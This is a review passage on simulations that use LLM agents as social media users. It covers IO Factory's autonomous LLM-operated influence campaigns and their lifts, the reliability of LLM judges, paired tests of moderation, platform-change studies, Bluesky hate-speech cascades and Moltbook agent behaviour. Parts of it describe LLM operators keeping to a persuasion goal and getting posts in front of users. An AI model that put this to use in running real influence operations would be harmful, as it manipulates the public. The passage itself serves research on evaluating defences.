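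The institutions campaign had the largest lift because the judge found far more posts that could change a score. Many posts about politics touch on public institutions, while few mention eating insects. Reach was 49% in both designs, so it does not explain the difference. Researchers can also set a different rate λ for each opinion, and doubling λ would roughly double the lift. The three lifts therefore do not show which opinion is easiest to change.

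Users' scores changed more than three times as often for institutions as for either insects or Russia, and the average change was larger, but the lift was only about two and a half times as large. Some of the changes probably cancelled each other out or would have happened without the campaign.

The size of the lift depends heavily on the update rule and the researchers' settings. Once an operator's post reaches a user and the judge rates it relevant, confident and persuasive, the rule moves the score, so a positive lift is almost guaranteed. The runs do provide evidence about earlier steps, such as whether LLM operators can keep to a goal for a whole campaign and get their posts in front of users.

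These campaigns provide little evidence about cascades. The measure of how much users relayed posts was 0.154 in the two-aim campaign and 0.002 in the institutions campaign, which the researchers describe as low. So most of the movement seems to have come from posts users saw directly, with few chains of sharing.

The average of 0.154 may be misleading, because its standard deviation was 0.375. One run with a value of 1.4 and twelve runs at 0.05 would produce almost exactly these figures. Watts's simulations had many failures and a rare success near the upper limit for cascades. The values for individual runs would show whether a similar pattern occurred here.

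Users may have influenced each other even though they reposted little. By the end of the institutions campaign, 43% of users' own posts discussed its topic, compared with 3% in the Russia campaign and 1% in the insects campaign. The paper also gives a "civilian-mediated reach" of about 9,300. If this is a count of users, nearly all of them saw campaign-related material through other users. The baseline runs did not measure how often users discussed the topic, so the campaign may not have caused most of that discussion.

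The simulator could also have caused the low relay rate, since cascades in OASIS are shallower than real ones. But in the Telegram simulation, LLM-run channels forwarded too much. Whether a simulation produces too much or too little sharing seems to depend on the platform and the model, so results from one simulator can't be used to correct the other.

### A language model as a measuring instrument

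People cannot read half a million exposures per run, so IO Factory depends on its LLM judge. If the judge rates every post as 20% too persuasive, the lift will be roughly 20% too large but keep its sign, whereas mistaking an attack for a defence moves the score in the wrong direction.

LLM judges are fairly good at recognising which side a text takes. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared a panel of three LLM judges with three people on 200 answers about ten topics. The panel's median rating correlated with the people's at 0.85, and the two fell on the same side of neutral 80.5% of the time. Short posts from a running debate may be harder. In an exploratory part of *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, two LLM judges gave the same stance label only 43.6% of the time and disagreed about whether an intervention had helped or hurt.

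Persuasiveness is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about it. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people comparing the same arguments agreed on the more persuasive one 56% of the time, barely better than chance. An LLM judge agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time. That is respectable, but giving each post a score, as IO Factory requires, is harder than choosing the better of two.

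Agreement among LLM judges does not prove that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three judges agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did, yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The texts were legal analyses, so the figures may not carry over to social media, but judges could share a bias on any subject. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats errors that judges share as a separate part of reliability, along with accuracy and sensitivity to irrelevant changes, such as reordering the options.

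Using the same judge in both runs of a pair removes errors that affect both runs equally, but not errors that affect operators' posts more than other posts. For example, a judge that overrates confident political prose will overstate the effect of a campaign that uses a lot of it.

In IO Factory, Gemma appears to have written the posts as well as judged them, so it may also give higher ratings to posts in its own style. Nasim and Fay used a judge from a different model family from the one that played their users, and ran it only after each simulation had finished. They also measured how persuasive the messages were but kept those ratings out of the agents' decisions. This lets a researcher test whether more persuasive messages changed more minds, which IO Factory's formula assumes.

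### Adding a defence to one of two runs

The same pairing can test a defence. The researcher runs the campaign twice with the same users, network and operators, and adds a content filter to one run. If the lift is 0.34 without the filter and 0.20 with it, the filter has prevented 0.14 points of movement, or about two fifths of the lift. A third run with the filter but no campaign would show whether the filter changes opinions by itself and how many ordinary posts it hides.

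IO Factory is better suited to testing defences that act before an exposure occurs, such as removal, reduced reach and account bans, because the simulation can calculate how many exposures they prevent and how the operators respond. A warning label acts on the reader, so its effect would probably have to be assumed, as in the threshold models, here as a change in trust in the source (τ) or persuasiveness (p). Prompts to reconsider would look almost useless in these runs because users hardly relayed anything, even if the prompts were effective on a real platform.

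The timing of moderation would matter too. Most of the movement in the two-aim campaign happened while operators were publishing their first posts, so a moderator who acted only once they were amplifying existing material would miss most of that campaign's effect. In the institutions campaign, the largest movement came later, during amplification.

Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, ran a paired test of this kind with a version of SimSoM, whose users follow fixed rules. They fitted the model to about 820,000 Italian tweets and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines. On each of 30 networks of 50,000 users, they simulated 306 days without moderation, then repeated the simulation with the five worst spreaders of low-quality content banned from day 186. They also tried a simpler method, deleting those accounts' later activity from the finished, unmoderated run.

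With the best method of choosing whom to ban, the estimate from deleting those accounts from old data was that low-quality content would fall by 7.5 percentage points. Banning them in the live simulation reduced it by 5.9 points, about a fifth less, because the remaining users reshared other low-quality posts instead. The difference was larger for the number of connections through which users reshared such content, which fell by 36% in the estimate and 11% in the live simulation. Estimates made this way are therefore likely to be too optimistic. Even the live figure may be too optimistic, since the simulated platform had no operator to replace the five banned accounts.

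A counter-campaign is harder to test because its success can depend on how the simulated users form opinions. Nasim and Fay gave equal budgets to two campaigns, one promoting a claim and one countering it, and let each spend early, late or throughout. When the audience was LLM agents, the promoting side did best by avoiding the countering side's schedule, while the countering side usually did best by matching the promoting side's, so no pair of schedules suited both. When the researchers replaced the LLM agents with agents that followed a numerical rule, keeping the networks and message deliveries the same, spending late became the best choice for both sides. A defender who tests only one kind of simulated user could therefore get the wrong advice about when to spend.

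The IO Factory paper reports no tests of any defence. It lists moderation, counter-campaigns and inoculation (preparing users in advance to recognise manipulation) as future work. In *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, Olejnik similarly suggests that security teams could add moderation, detection or a different recommender and watch how the campaign responds.

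### Limits and calibration

The researchers state three limits. The users, platform rules and opinion scale are artificial, so the lifts are not estimates of real persuasion. The LLM judge's ratings should not be treated as ground truth. The results also depend on the model, because the same kind of LLM designs the narratives, chooses actions, writes posts and rates them. Olejnik reports that the system ran with Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2 as well, and that GLM-5.2 produced noticeably different narratives. These runs show that the software works with other models, but not that the lifts would be the same.

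Their plans address each limit. They want to compare the judge with human annotators, report how results change with different judge prompts and models, and routinely test across several models. They also propose shared benchmark scenarios and, where ethical and possible, comparisons with real observations.

The Telegram simulation is an example of the last step. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built it from messages posted between March and May 2025, then tested it on June to August, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. The simulated channels reacted to the war without instructions to do so, and their daily activity had a correlation of 0.86 with the real figures, compared with 0.64 for simple statistical forecasts. The simulation still underestimated the surge, which reached ten times the normal level in the real data.

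Sharing would be a good place to start checking IO Factory against real data, because researchers have records of how often people repost material from known campaigns, but nobody has a record of how far each post moved each reader's opinion. Matching the repost records would not validate the simulator's opinion scores, but it would show whether the simulator can be used to study cascades.

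## Platform changes and hate-speech moderation tested on simulated users

IO Factory left defences for later work. Three other studies have tested platform changes or moderation on users run by LLMs, though none includes operator accounts. Their results are still relevant because defences against operators also depend on how users respond. All three relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between studies using three different models.

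### A platform with 500 users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal platform on which users can only post, repost and follow. Each of the 500 simulated users has a persona from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and an LLM adds details such as an occupation and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user may write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. The user sees ten posts, five from accounts they follow and five widely reposted ones from strangers.

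The users sorted themselves by party. The E–I index, which is the share of follow links that cross political groups minus the share that stay within them, averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of links stayed within a group. Attention was also very unequal. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts.

The third pattern, outsized influence for extreme users, was much weaker. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly more reposts (0.09). Partisanship therefore accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs its correlation with follower numbers was 0.01.

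Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm. They suggest a feedback loop in which people repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through the reposts, and those accounts gain followers. But half of each simulated feed consists of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm, and their first test shows how much it contributes.

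### Six changes to the platform

The researchers tested six changes, each in a stronger form than a real platform would probably accept. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Change | Followers of the top user | Reposts of the top post | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | 57 | Extreme users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | No measurable effect on party sorting or extreme users |
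| Boost posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Boost constructive posts | 168 | 180 | Less party sorting and less influence for extreme users, but slightly more unequal attention |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More reposting and following |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Slightly more unequal attention |

Showing posts in chronological order had the largest effect. It cut the top user's following by almost three quarters and lowered the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51. (The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one user has them all.) The recommendation algorithm was therefore responsible for much of the inequality, but not for the sorting by party, which didn't improve. Truong and colleagues found that hubs make a network more vulnerable to operators, so a change that reduces their following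 might also limit a campaign. However, the link between extremity and influence became stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is neutral.

The platform boosted constructive posts, using software that rates empathy and reasoning. Cross-group links rose from about 8% of the total to 13%, which moved the E–I index to −0.74. Boosting constructive posts was the only change that substantially weakened the association between partisanship and influence. Attention became slightly more concentrated because a small set of posts kept scoring highly.

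Showing users more posts from the other party did almost nothing, because they kept engaging with their own side. Hiding the counts raised reposts from 53% to 59% of posting activity. The agents' stated reasons suggest they had used follower counts to decide whom to follow. If people do the same, hiding the counts would help an operator whose new accounts have no followers.

Larooij and Törnberg treat the effects as upper bounds on what a real platform could achieve. That holds only if people respond no more strongly than GPT-4o-mini does, which nobody has checked. One sign of a difference is that the simulated users kept posting and reposting at about the same rate with a chronological feed, whereas earlier research had found that such feeds often reduce engagement. The program chooses who acts at each step, so simulated users cannot leave when they lose interest. The researchers repeated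 the base simulation with two other models and saw the same general patterns, but they report the six changes only for GPT-4o-mini.

### Moving news up the feed

The second study, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compares ways of getting users to engage with verified news. Its 13,835 agents each have a name, age, gender and level of education, and they react to real tweets. Each agent is randomly assigned either an ordinary feed of 40 posts or one of four altered feeds, in which news replaces some of the posts. In one altered feed, the news appears to come from celebrities such as Taylor Swift.

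| Feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Two added, under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

An action is a like, comment, repost or follow. Moving news to the top produces by far the most actions and by far the largest share of the total. Four news posts rank second by number of actions, slightly ahead of two celebrity posts, which rank second by share.

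The size of the winning effect is probably an artefact. In the ordinary feed, 70% of all actions went to the first three posts. Agents engaged with 85% of ordinary posts in first place and 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. Content made little difference at the top, where an ordinary post received 0.99 actions on average and a news post 0.94. People also favour the top of a feed because they scroll and then stop, but the agents received all 40 posts in a single prompt, and language models tend to use some parts of a long prompt more than others. The researchers therefore advise caution about the size of the effect and propose separating a post's rank in the feed from its position in the prompt.

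A test of reduced reach would have the same problem. Moving an operator's post from first to eleventh place in this feed would look almost as effective as deleting it, regardless of how real users behave.

The researchers compared one of their simulated interventions with a field experiment on YouTube, in which Yu and colleagues had changed the site's recommendations so that participants saw more news. The share of news was 12.0 percentage points higher than in the control group among recommended videos and 16.3 points higher among watched videos, so the increase in watching was 1.36 times the increase in recommendations. In the simulation, this ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

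This is encouraging, but the closeness of the match depends on how the increase in recommendations is measured. Yu and colleagues reported 8.7 points, which the new study recalculated from their data so that exposure and viewing were measured in the same way. The recalculation is reasonable, but the original figure would give a human ratio of about 1.9. Watching a video is also different from liking a tweet. Most importantly, the check covers only adding news. The researchers knew of no comparable human study of the celebrity posts or of moving news to the top, so the ranking is untested.

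The ranking was much the same for agents of every age, gender and education level. The most responsive education group engaged with news only about 20% more than the least responsive, whereas adding two news posts increased engagement more than eightfold. This might mean that the interventions work for everyone, or that a persona of a name and three facts has little effect on GPT-4o-mini's responses. The study also cannot show how news would spread, because agents could not write new posts and each feed was a random sample from a fixed collection, so one agent's repost never reached another.

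### Hate-speech cascades on Bluesky

The third study, *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026), does simulate cascades, and it starts from real ones. Huang collected the 2,000 most reposted English-language posts on Bluesky, a platform similar to X, over 102 days from January to April 2026. The test cases were three hateful posts and one harmless post about entertainment.

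| | Anti-trans | Islamophobic | Against diversity programmes | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the cascade | 2,241 | 2,714 | 2,929 | 3,919 |
| Reposts directly from the original | 84% | 93% | 88% | 26% |
| Longest chain of reposts | 6 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Hours to reach half of final size | 13.7 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 8.3 |

More than 97% of the accounts that reposted each hateful post were hostile to its target. The hateful cascades were star-shaped, with most reposts traced directly to the original account, while the harmless post passed along chains of followers. Bluesky does not record where a user saw a post, so Huang assumed that each user saw it through the most recent earlier reposter they followed, or from the original account if they followed none. Some users counted as reposting directly may therefore have seen the post another way. Huang thinks algorithmic feeds carried much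 of the hateful content.

In the simulation, GPT-4o-mini receives the text of a post, the number of accounts the user follows that have already reposted it, and a profile of the user's community, stance, account type and history of engaging with toxic posts. The model predicts the probability that the user will repost, and a random draw then determines whether they do. Huang first asked the model to play the user, but it often refused to share hate speech. Reposting rates were 0–5% for hateful posts and 92% for the harmless one, the reverse of what the simulation needed.

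The simulated cascades could not match the real ones in size. Even if every user who saw a hateful post had reposted it, the follower network would have carried the post to only 8–24% of the accounts that actually shared it, compared with 87% for the harmless post. Huang therefore compared other properties. The table shows average errors over the three hateful cascades for three of the eight kinds of simulated user.

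| Simulated users | Hostile share (percentage points) | Average distance between sharers | Toxicity pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with individual profiles | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.079 |
| LLM without profiles | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.171 |
| Fixed rule based on toxicity | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.014 |

The distance is the number of steps between two sharers in the tree of reposts. It was between 2.2 and 2.5 in the real cascades, so an error of 0.73 is almost a third of the real distance. The toxicity pattern measures whether reposts connect users with similar histories of toxic engagement more often than follow links do. For the post about diversity programmes, the LLM with profiles predicted that reposts would connect such users less often than follow links, but in the data they did so more often. The real figure is based on only 19 links.

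The LLM with profiles was not the most accurate on any of these measures. Huang gives more weight to a different result. With the population held fixed, 98–100% of the LLM's simulated sharers were hostile for hateful posts and 0% for the harmless one, while rules that did not use the post's content could not distinguish between the two kinds of post.

The match is less impressive for two reasons. First, the simulation includes only accounts that actually reposted the post. Nearly all of them were hostile, so almost any rule will produce hostile sharers, and the simulation cannot test whether the model can identify users who would have scrolled past. Second, the instructions give the model much of the answer. They set the probability of sharing inflammatory content at 0.7–0.95 for hostile users who engage with toxic posts and at 0.2–0.5 for sympathetic users. Huang got similar results with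 another model, Qwen3.5-9B, but used the same instructions.

### Four kinds of moderation

Huang then tested four interventions and measured their effect on both kinds of cascade.

| Intervention | Hateful cascades | Harmless cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the post for 30 minutes | 0.7% smaller | 0.03% smaller |
| Hold the post for six hours | 42% smaller | 13% smaller |
| Remove the tenth of users with the most toxic history | 10.2% smaller | 5.7% smaller |
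| Add a warning label | 19.6% larger | 29.7% smaller |
| Block reposts of reposts | 11.7% smaller | 74% smaller |

For the first two rows and the last, Huang ran the cascade to the end and then deleted the reposts that the measure would have affected. The 42% is therefore only the share of reposts that fell within the first six hours. On a real platform, a post held for six hours might start spreading six hours later and reach just as many people. Verdolotti and colleagues found that the same shortcut made a simulated ban look more effective than it was.

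Huang saw removing toxic users as the best compromise. But every simulated user had reposted, so removing any tenth of them would shrink a cascade by about a tenth. A comparison with removing a random tenth would show whether targeting toxic users has any extra effect. The figure also leaves out the anti-trans cascade, which grew when users were removed. Huang attributes this growth to the cascade's sparse network, but with at most 182 reachable users and apparently three runs, it could also be chance.

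The warning label produced the most surprising result, so Huang repeated the test with five wordings in three positions. The anti-trans cascade grew by 29–48% in all 15 versions. The cascade about diversity programmes grew by at most about 5%, and the Islamophobic one hardly changed. Huang compares this to the implied truth effect, in which readers trust unlabelled headlines more because other headlines carry labels. The effects differ, though, because here the labelled post itself spread further.

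The model's instructions may explain this result. The model was told that hostile users readily share inflammatory posts, and labelling a post as hateful confirms that it is inflammatory. The same label makes a harmless post look controversial, which would explain why that cascade shrank. Real users could still respond in the same way, since one field study reviewed by Tessa and colleagues found more engagement with labelled posts, but the simulation adds little evidence either way.

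Huang also collected three more hateful cascades to test whether four findings from the real data would hold: near-unanimous hostility, slightly more reposting across communities than expected from the follow links, the toxicity pattern and the star shape. Each finding held in only three of the six cascades, and for three of the findings, those were the three original cascades. In the new ones, only 1–20% of the accounts that reposted were hostile, and the longest chains had 24 to 38 steps. Huang explains the difference by saying that the original posts used coded language, while the new ones were explicit enough that people shared them in protest. This is plausible, but Huang proposed the distinction after seeing the results, and it is based on only six cascades.

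In one of the new cascades, 82% of reposts were reposts of other reposts, and more than half of the accounts supported the group under attack. Blocking reposts of reposts would have removed most of that cascade, including much of the protest. A platform that had tested the measure only on the first three cascades would have expected it to remove about 12%.

### When can an LLM stand in for a person?

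Simulated users run by LLMs have an advantage over those run by fixed rules, which ignore what a post says. An LLM can read the post, connect it to a user's background and react to wording the researcher didn't anticipate. Larooij and Törnberg argue that with simple rules they could hardly have studied the feedback between provocative posts and follower growth, because it depends on both what people write and who follows whom. The study of news feeds also cites some support from human data, in research where LLM personas reproduced 76% of the experimental marketing findings tested.

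The most thorough criticism of the method comes from the same two researchers. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations with LLM agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable to people or to another LLM. Roughly half compared their results with human data or made some other objective comparison, but the comparison often didn't test what the simulation was meant to explain. For example, a simulation of how an algorithm affects sharing needs to be checked against data on how people share, and posts that sound human give it little support.

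Most of the 35 studies also drew their conclusions from a single run, although the same prompt can produce different answers each time. Cost is one reason. By the review's estimate, a run with 100 agents and 100 steps cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a stronger one. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 to $100,000. (The review gives half a million dollars for the stronger model, but its own prices imply the lower figure.)

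Two further objections concern the models. Nobody can reliably trace why an LLM gave a particular answer, so a surprising result is hard to explain or correct. LLMs also misrepresent people, because they tend to be too polite and wordy and often exaggerate a social group's stereotypes when playing one of its members. A simulated partisan may therefore be more partisan than a real one, which would affect any measure of party sorting.

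Training data causes a subtler problem, which the review calls data leakage. LLMs are trained on research about echo chambers, so they may reproduce them because the simulation resembles what that research describes. This applies to Larooij and Törnberg's own experiment, since the main evidence for it is that it produces well-known patterns. They present its findings as a starting point for further research. Leakage is less likely with Huang's cascades because they happened after GPT-4o-mini was trained, but the instructions supplied similar information.

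Direct comparisons with people suggest that LLMs predict human behaviour better than they simulate it. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) built 30 tasks from classic social experiments. In one version, a model predicted whether a change in the situation would raise or lower some outcome. In the other, copies of the model played the participants with and without the change. The best model had a net score of 0.847 for predicting the direction of the effect but only 0.453 for simulating it, where 1 would be perfect. Simulations also did worse when more steps separated the change from the outcome, which suggests they may simulate cascades poorly. The presence of the classic experiments' results in the model's training data may have inflated the prediction score.

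Simulated users can also err consistently in one direction. Agents in OASIS followed early likes and dislikes more than people did, according to Larooij and Törnberg's review. A simulation with such users would exaggerate how much an operator gains by having a few accounts like a post as soon as it appears.

### Why a matching cascade is not enough

Suppose 1,000 users each see a post from two accounts they follow, and 360 of them share it. Two different rules fit this observation. Under simple contagion, each exposure has a 0.2 probability of leading a user to share, so 1 − 0.8², or 36%, share after two exposures. Under a threshold rule, 36% of users share once two contacts have shared, and nobody shares after only one.

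If the platform bans one of the two accounts that each user saw, 200 users still share the post under the first rule and none do under the second. Both models matched the observed cascade exactly, yet one predicts a 44% reduction in shares and the other 100%. An LLM could follow either rule, or neither, and still produce 360 shares. Data on users who saw the post only once would settle this case, which is one reason to measure response functions directly.

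*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the same point about LLM simulations in general. It therefore tests a proposed rule by intervening on it and measuring the effect, then checks whether the effect persists when the model or wording changes.

Matching each user's behaviour separately does not solve the problem either. Zheng and colleagues prove this with a small example, adapted here to social media posts. Two users each decide at random whether to share a post, then decide again. The first user always repeats their initial choice. The second user does too, unless the platform reveals the first user's initial choice. A human second user then copies that choice, while a simulated one does the opposite. Each user, human or simulated, still shares half of the time in each round, whether or not the choice is revealed. But the simulation gets the direction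 of the effect on agreement wrong. Revealing the choice raises the chance that the two users agree in the second round from 50% to 100% among people, but lowers it from 50% to 0% in the simulation.

Some interventions also create situations that the original data never contained. None of the simulations that Huang matched to the Bluesky data included a warning label, so even a close match could not show how users would respond to one. The same is true of a quiz before sharing or a notice that an account may be automated.

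An overall match can also hide instability. Ye and colleagues point out that an echo chamber may appear in every run while many of its agents change sides from one run to the next. They argue that claims about interventions need the strictest tests, because a platform may act on them. For the studies in this section, that would mean repeating each intervention with several models, different persona formats and different orders of posts within the prompt.

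### Correcting simulated users with human data

A successful comparison with people validates a model only for what the researchers compared. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman criticises the common practice of reproducing a few human results and then trusting the model on new questions. Small errors can mislead if they are related to what the researcher wants to measure. For example, a model might predict Democrats' reactions to a label better than Republicans'. Its average error could be small, but a comparison of the two parties would be wrong.

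Hullman and three co-authors recommend statistical calibration, which uses a small amount of human data to correct a large amount of simulated data. Suppose a label reduces sharing by 12 percentage points in a simulation of 10,000 users. Researchers also test the label on 500 people and on simulated versions of the same 500. Sharing falls by 7 points among the people and 11 among their simulated versions, so the simulated effect is 4 points too large. Subtracting 4 from 12 gives a corrected estimate of 8 points.

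In the few demonstrations with human participants that Hullman describes, adding simulated answers improved precision no more than recruiting about 15% more people would have, even when the simulated sample was far larger than the human one. At that upper limit, a test with 1,000 people would be about as precise as one with 1,150. The method also needs human data on the intervention, so it cannot evaluate a defence that nobody has tried on people. It corrects individual responses, such as the effect of a label on the chance of sharing, but does not show what happens when users influence one another. A researcher could put the corrected response into a cascade model, but would still have to check the resulting cascades against a real intervention.

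## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

The simulated users in those studies acted only when a researcher's program prompted them. On Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026, thousands of people let their own AI agents post, comment and vote in public. Although nobody designed the site as an experiment, its archive is probably the largest record of LLM agents replying to one another, and researchers have searched it for cascades.

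### Who runs the accounts

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. As Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues explain in *Form Without Function* (2026), an owner installs a Moltbook add-on, and the agent then downloads an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Owners choose the model and can write a personality for the agent, but every agent using the add-on gets the same file.

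The number of agents on Moltbook depends on whether inactive accounts are included. The homepage advertised more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but studies of activity found far fewer. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 accounts that posted between 27 January and 9 March. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026, revised in October).

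How many of Moltbook's agents acted by themselves is disputed. On 31 January, the security company Wiz reported to Moltbook that anyone could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes 1.5 million registered agents belonging to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A person could also post as an "agent" with an ordinary web request, because the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But the ratio only measures ownership, and someone who owns 88 agents may still let them write their own posts.

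Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. Agents that wake on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while agents prompted by a person should post irregularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced.

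The second figure is probably too high. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time scores √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71, with no human involved, which puts it in the ambiguous middle group. Security problems also took the site offline for 44 hours at the start of February. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown would score above 1, unless Li excluded that gap from the calculation.

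Li uses the shutdown as the main check on the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But the paper contradicts itself about what followed, reporting both that the human-influenced accounts came back first and that the scheduled agents resumed before the humans did. Human direction was clearly common on Moltbook, but this method cannot establish how common.

The same doubt applies to the site's most famous product, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Yee and Sharma (2026), in *Molt Dynamics*, say it arose among agents without human prompting, whereas Li traces its founding post to an account with irregular timing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) takes a reasonable middle position, "delegated agency", in which people write the instructions and the agents carry them out while reacting to one another.

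### Phrases counted as cascades

Yee and Sharma's March 2026 study is the most direct attempt to measure cascades on Moltbook, covering 90,704 active agents between 28 January and 20 February. Agents on the site post, comment and vote, but there are no chains of reposts to follow, so the researchers tracked wording. They counted a sequence of two to five words as a cascade if it appeared in several agents' posts, and counted each agent that used it as an adoption.

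They found 10,000 cascades of phrases, 317 of add-on skills and six of behavioural conventions. The median cascade had 158 adoptions, the mean was 322.5 and the largest reached 48,858. The round number of phrases suggests that the program stopped at 10,000, in which case these sizes describe whichever phrases it kept. The paper also gives a total of 8.6 million adoptions, which would make the mean about 832 rather than 322.5. The total may include repeated uses by the same agent.

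Cascades above a size of 104 roughly follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so cascades at least ten times as large are about 37 times as rare. Yee and Sharma note that human information cascades have similar exponents, but the power law fitted only marginally better than a lognormal distribution, another curve with a long tail. Ordinary language also has a few very common phrases and many rare ones, so phrase counts can have a long tail even if nothing has spread. If the largest cascade counts each agent once, more than half of all active agents used the same few words, which could easily be a stock expression.

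### The effect of repeated exposure

Yee and Sharma then modelled how the chance of adopting a phrase changes with E, the number of earlier exposures to it. Their fitted equation is

log(odds of adoption) = −4.88 + 0.328E − 0.0074E²,

where the odds are the probability of adopting divided by the probability of not adopting. Converting the equation back into probabilities gives the following.

| Earlier exposures | Probability of adopting |
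|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 21.8% |
| 30 | 15.4% |

The researchers take the negative E² term as evidence of "saturating" contagion, in which each further exposure matters less. They contrast this with complex contagion, where repeated exposure should accelerate adoption, and with simple contagion, which they expect to give a straight line.

The negative term can't support that conclusion, because it applies to the log-odds of adoption, not the probability. In the fitted equation, each exposure up to about the thirteenth adds more to the probability than the one before, which looks more like complex contagion. Simple contagion would also produce a negative term. If each exposure independently has a 1% chance of causing adoption, the second doubles the odds of adoption, while the twentieth raises them by only about 6%. The study's main test therefore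 doesn't distinguish between the three models, though saturation is the study's preferred answer. Exposure also predicts adoption poorly, scoring 0.028 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

A second model, fitted to 100 of the cascades, estimates how quickly agents adopt a phrase. Each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption at that moment. Taken literally, ten exposures would cut the rate to about 0.2% of its starting value, whereas in the first model they make adoption almost 12 times as likely. Yee and Sharma reconcile the two results by arguing that agents become less responsive as exposures accumulate. The rate could also fall without any agent changing, because agents inclined to use a phrase do so early and only the reluctant ones remain.

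### The same phrase without any influence

All of this assumes that an agent that uses a phrase after others have used it got it from them. The phrase "my human" shows why this assumption is unsafe. Ning Li found this way of referring to owners in 17.2% of content before the shutdown and 4.4% afterwards, and traced it to Moltbook's documentation, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Thousands of agents could have taken the phrase from the documentation rather than from each other, and it would still count as an enormous cascade.

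A shared model has the same effect as a shared file, because two agents built on the same LLM will often choose the same words when given similar instructions and the same topic. Yee and Sharma acknowledge that they could not see which model any agent ran. Their equation gives a 0.75% chance of adoption with no exposure. If that held for all 90,704 agents, roughly 680 would use a typical phrase without having seen it, twice the number of agents in the average cascade.

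Shared origin can also make exposure appear to cause adoption. Suppose a phrase appears by chance in one post in 200. An agent that writes two posts has a 1% chance of using it, and one that writes 40 has an 18% chance. The busier agent also talks to more agents, so it sees the phrase more often. A graph of adoption against exposure would then rise from 1% to 18%, even though no agent had influenced another.

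Such accidental matches are far more likely when only two words have to match. If two unrelated posts have a one in ten chance of agreeing on each successive word, they are 1,000 times as likely to match on two words as on five. Longer matches are better evidence of copying, but not necessarily of persuasion, because an owner can paste one slogan into dozens of accounts. An earlier analysis that Li cites found that about a third of all messages were duplicates of viral templates.

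### Comparisons that would separate the two

One remedy is to shuffle the texts among posts from the same community and day, while keeping each post's time, author and community. Each phrase would stay as common and each agent would post as often as before, but what an agent wrote would no longer depend on what it had read. Repeating the shuffle 1,000 times would show what the exposure curve looks like without contagion. Only the part of the real curve above the shuffled ones would need an explanation beyond how common phrases are and how often agents post.

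Researchers have used such tests on people. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) kept the events of each match and shuffled the players' identities 1,000 times to see whether cheating followed exposure more often than expected by chance. In *Dose-response functions and surrogate models for exploring social contagion* (2021), shuffled data reproduced the real exposure curve once the shuffling preserved how often each person changed behaviour. The researchers had first suspected contagion but concluded that their data were not sufficient evidence for it.

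The shuffle has to account for ownership and timing. If one owner's agents share a prompt and often reply to each other, swapping their texts with those of other owners' agents would make the prompt's effect look like contagion. A shuffle within each day would also hide anything that spreads within an hour, and on Moltbook the median post gets its first comment after 55 seconds.

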